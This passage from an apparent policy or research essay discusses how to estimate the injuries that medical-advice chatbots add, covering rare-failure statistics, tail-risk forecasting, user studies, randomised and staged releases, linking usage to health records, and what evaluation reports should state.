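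The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000, too low by a factor of 21, when the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were about as accurate as assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The same method could estimate how often a model wrongly tells people to wait, if clinicians checked the grader's judgements.

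### Faults too rare for an ordinary test

A model that passes all 3,000 tests in an evaluation could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. More generally, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 faulty outputs in 10 million uses. If each faulty output raised the chance of an injury by ten percentage points, the fault could add 1,000 injuries.

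Small clinical studies leave much more uncertainty about the rate of harm. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops among 98 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. The study also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the chatbot was safer than an ordinary interview.

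Evaluators can learn more from each test if they estimate the probability of a dangerous reply instead of recording only whether one occurred. If a message produces a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 95 percent chance that 500 sampled replies will include none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can estimate a probability this small from 500 samples. It draws them from an unsafe version of the model, which produces dangerous replies often, and weights each reply to correct for the difference. If the unsafe version writes a particular reply 100 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth of an occurrence.

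This gives the risk for one message, but users send millions of different ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) estimates the chance of a dangerous reply to each message in a small test set, then extrapolates to the riskiest messages in a much larger one. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 messages have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a dangerous reply, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion at each further tenfold step, to about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Each message in that last group would then have at least a 1 in 60 chance of a dangerous reply, although a test of 1,000 messages would probably include none of them.

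Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is useful to a company that wants to know whether anyone will get instructions for making a dangerous chemical, but less useful for attribution, where a factor of ten could separate 100 injuries from 1,000. The forecasts also focus on the riskiest messages and on whether a behaviour will appear at all, whereas the chain requires the average fault rate over all uses.

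*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimating how often a model fails hides real failures, while overestimating it wastes auditors' time. Deliberately searching for the worst failures can show how a model fails without showing how often. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of severe behaviour varied substantially with the mix of prompts.

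Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of messages as the testers. If they don't, past behaviour may not be enough to predict what a model will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, and a hospital that then uses it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. They construct two internal models that fit everything observed so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Their proof concerns systems that always choose what they calculate to be best, which real chatbots may not do. It is still a good reason to keep measuring after release.

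### What people do with the answers

Evaluators have to study people to estimate the last factor in the chain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what conditions might be involved and what care they would seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent.

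The conversations show where information was lost. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants left important details out of their first message. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their answers. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

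Testing the models alone would therefore have suggested that about 5 percent of people would fail to identify a relevant condition, but more than 65 percent did. We can't attribute all those failures to the models, because roughly half the control group failed too. The control group was significantly better at naming conditions, but the groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, which matters more for injuries.

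When simulated patients replaced the participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, but their results for each scenario didn't predict how real people would do. Scores on medical exam questions were also poor predictors.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their results are for older models. Participants also faced no real danger, and someone with actual chest pain might describe it more carefully or ignore reassuring advice. Despite these limits, the study shows that evaluators need to test people and models together.

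Surveys can roughly estimate how often people act on advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 used chatbots for health information. Of these, 30 said they followed the advice and 12 said they cross-checked it. The sample is small, and people may misremember or follow only advice they already agreed with. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on self-diagnosis relied largely on what people said they intended to do.

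A better approach is to include wrong answers on purpose and see who follows them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 skin cases with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The cases were exercises, so nobody was hurt. The model's help improved the physicians' accuracy overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers.

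Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients when clinicians used an AI tool that reviewed their notes and suggested changes. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without the tool. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more failures per 1,000 patients.

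Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs linked to its most serious alerts, and judged 42 of them to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, and independent reviewers found no link between the tool and any of the 33 deaths or hospitalisations in the trial. So the trial detected no harm from a fault rate of about 4 percent in the riskiest cases. The tool may still have caused some harm, because the trial couldn't rule out one extra failure per 1,000 patients. That is 100 in 100,000, or ten times the advice model's added risk.

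Trials like this are still rare. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies of triage tools to review, and all four tools used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose we randomly assign people to use the advice model or no AI for a year. We want an 80 percent chance of detecting its effect, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. With R₁ and R₀ as the two risks, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

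(1.96 + 0.84)² × [R₁(1 − R₁) + R₀(1 − R₀)]/(R₁ − R₀)²

The difference between the risks appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the sample.

| Comparator | Injuries per 100,000, comparator against advice model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 against 40 | 549,000 |
| Web search | 35 against 40 | 2.4 million |
| Predecessor | 45 against 40 | 2.7 million |
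| Feasible safer design | 36 against 40 | 3.7 million |

If we compared 549,000 people who use the model with 549,000 who use no AI, we would expect about 220 injuries in the first group and 165 in the second. The 95 percent range for the added risk would then be about 3 to 17 in 100,000, so the model could be adding 300 to 1,700 injuries among its 10 million users. A study of this size can usually show that the model does harm, but its estimate of how much is imprecise.

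Harm is easier to detect in a trial that studies only the people most likely to be affected. Suppose all the faulty replies go to one million users who ask about symptoms. Their injuries rise from 1,000 to 2,000, while injuries among the other nine million users stay the same. A trial limited to users who ask about symptoms would need only about 23,500 people per group. The result wouldn't apply to other users, so evaluators would have to check separately whether the model harms them in some other way.

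They could also measure a more common event that can lead to the injury. In the earlier example, the model harms people only by making them delay medical care, and 3 percent of users delay instead of 2 percent. A trial could detect that difference with about 3,800 people per group. They could then use medical records to estimate how much delay raises the risk of injury. In the example it adds about one percentage point, so 100,000 extra delays would imply 1,000 extra injuries.

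This shortcut fails if the intermediate step doesn't predict the injury well. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with the AI tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but their patients didn't clearly do better. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

### Randomised and staged releases

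AI companies already have enough users to run large trials. The advice model's company could compare its current model with the safer design by assigning five million users to each for a year, more than the 3.7 million per group it would need. Both groups would be ordinary users, so the results would apply to the people who use the product.

A staged release is a less demanding kind of randomized trial. The company gives the new model to a random half of its users first and to the rest later. If the gap were only three months, there would be about a quarter as many injuries to compare as in a full year. Even if the comparison were with no AI, as in a staged release of a new advice feature, the study would then need about 2.2 million people per group instead of 549,000. Many people in the delayed group would also use a competitor's chatbot in the meantime, which would make the difference harder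 to detect.

When people share advice, a company may need to randomise whole towns or regions. Agweyu and colleagues assigned clinicians rather than patients to groups because a clinician who had used the tool for one patient might treat later patients differently. Even so, a technical error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool. Randomising by region also requires more people, because injuries in one place tend to have common causes. If m people live in each region and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10,000 people per region, a correlation of just 0.0001 would nearly double it.

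Randomisation is easiest to justify when nobody knows which version is safer, or when the company can't switch everyone at once. It would be wrong to give half the users a model that the company believes is more dangerous in order to measure the harm. If the model gives medical advice, users should know that they are in a study and be able to leave, and an independent board should be able to stop the study. If the board looked at the results every month, it would need stricter statistical thresholds, because repeated checks produce more false alarms.

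A company that releases a new model to everybody at once exposes its users to an unknown risk, as it would by experimenting on them, and it learns much less than it would from an experiment. This is one response to people who object to companies experimenting on their users at all.

### Comparing injuries across updates

If a company didn't randomise a release, researchers could compare injury rates before and after an update, the kind of natural experiment that Parikh and colleagues recommend, but such comparisons can easily mislead. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI also changed the instructions that accompany each conversation. An evaluator who knew only when the new model was released could credit it with an improvement that began weeks earlier.

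A comparison group helps separate the effect of a model update from other changes. Suppose injuries fall from 45 to 40 per 100,000 among users after an update, and from 32 to 30 among similar non-users. If users' injuries would also have fallen by two without the update, the update accounts for a reduction of three per 100,000 rather than five. Researchers can check this assumption by comparing the two groups' trends before the update. They should also study several updates, since a flu season or a new treatment could coincide with any one of them.

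Letting users choose a version is much less informative. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions with a public symptom checker that offered both an older questionnaire and a conversational version. People who preferred to chat may have differed in age, illness or anxiety from those who preferred the form. The logs also recorded whether people intended to seek care, but this doesn't show whether they saw a doctor.

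Before-and-after studies raise fewer ethical objections than trials because researchers don't decide who gets which model. But the researchers need advance notice of updates and access to the dates of smaller changes, which companies often treat as confidential.

### Linking usage to health records

Linking companies' records of who used a model with hospitals' records of who was injured would let researchers compare users with non-users on a large enough scale to detect rare injuries. They could also adjust for earlier illness, which usage logs alone may not show.

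Errors in matching can distort the results. If researchers miss 20 percent of injuries in both groups, the advice model's figures become 32 and 24 in 100,000. The relative risk is still 1.33, but the added risk falls from 10 to 8. If they miss 20 percent only among non-users, the figures become 40 and 24, and the relative risk rises to 1.67. A report should therefore give the matching rate for each group.

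Linking conversations to medical records creates a serious privacy risk, since a conversation about suicide or an unwanted pregnancy could become even more revealing when combined with the person's medical history. An independent intermediary could match the records and give researchers only what they need, such as the model version, the date, the type of question and whether a grader judged the reply faulty. Researchers rarely need the full text, but they could read a small sample in a secure facility to check the grader. They shouldn't publish figures for groups small enough for readers to identify someone.

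Asking for consent protects people but makes the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attachments. If people save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the excluded conversations could be the ones where bad advice matters most. Evaluators could at least use aggregate data that doesn't identify anyone to compare the age and previous health of people who agreed with those of people who refused.

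### What a report should state

Existing guidelines for reporting medical evaluations cover part of what attribution requires. The TRIPOD-LLM checklist, as reproduced in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), includes the model's name and version, the testing dates, the intended users and the background of the people who judged the outputs. If the developers updated the model, they should also report how it performed afterwards. These details identify the exposure, but readers would need several other details to estimate how many injuries the model added. The table gives these for the advice model.

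| Item | What the advice model's report could state |
|---|---|
| Comparator | No AI: 30 injuries per 100,000. Feasible safer design: 36 |
| Exposure | 10 million users, one use each, 200,000 faulty replies |
| Net effect | 1,000 more injuries than with no AI |
| Gross effects | Between 1,000 and 4,000 injuries caused, and between zero and 3,000 prevented |
| Subgroups | Near a clinic, injuries fell from 2,500 to 1,000. Elsewhere, they rose from 500 to 3,000 |
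| Uncertainty | A range for the net effect and for each factor in the chain |
| Logs | What the company keeps, for how long, and who can ask for it |

Subgroup figures narrow the range for the gross effects, as shown earlier, but evaluators should choose the subgroups before they see the results. If they try 20 ways of dividing a harmless model's users, they can expect about one to look significant at the 5 percent level by chance.

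A report should also state how thoroughly the evaluators searched for harm. A finding of no injuries is weak evidence of safety if they relied on user complaints, and much stronger evidence if they searched hospital records for 500,000 people. When they find no injuries, they should report an upper bound on the injury rate.

Logs need to last long enough for an injured person to discover the harm and bring a claim. Keeping every conversation for years would create other dangers, so a company could keep a short record of the model version, settings and safety warnings, and let users save the full text. It should also preserve old versions of the model for replaying conversations.

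### Whether measurement penalises careful developers

Suppose two companies' models each add 1,000 injuries a year. The first company links its logs to hospital records and reports all 1,000, while the second counts only complaints and reports 20. Customers may conclude that the first model is 50 times as dangerous, and injured users can cite the first company's report in court. If that company fails to fix the problem it found, it may also face punitive damages for ignoring a known danger. Its lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it not to link its logs to hospital records.

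This is a strong objection to voluntary measurement. Requiring the same measurements from every company with many users would remove most of the disadvantage. Outsiders can already compare fault rates without the companies' help, as in the voting test. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on a public collection of chats were still informative, though less accurate than those based on OpenAI's own data. Injury rates are harder for outsiders to measure because the companies own the usage data.

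The presumption suggested earlier about missing logs would also give companies less reason to stay ignorant of harms. Legislators could make safety studies inadmissible as evidence, but this would take away some of the best evidence injured people have. A narrower protection would let claimants use a study's results but not treat the decision to run it as an admission of fault. The company would remain responsible for how it responded to what it found.

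Good measurements can help a company too. If the advice model's relative risk is 1.33 and detailed data show no group with a higher one, the company has a much better answer to an individual claim than it would without those data. It might also discover that nearly all the added injuries come from one kind of reply, and fixing those replies would cost less than defending claims over them.

A small developer's model with only 100,000 users would cause too few additional injuries for a study of those users to detect reliably. The developer could still record model versions and faulty replies in a standard format so that researchers could combine its data with data from similar products.
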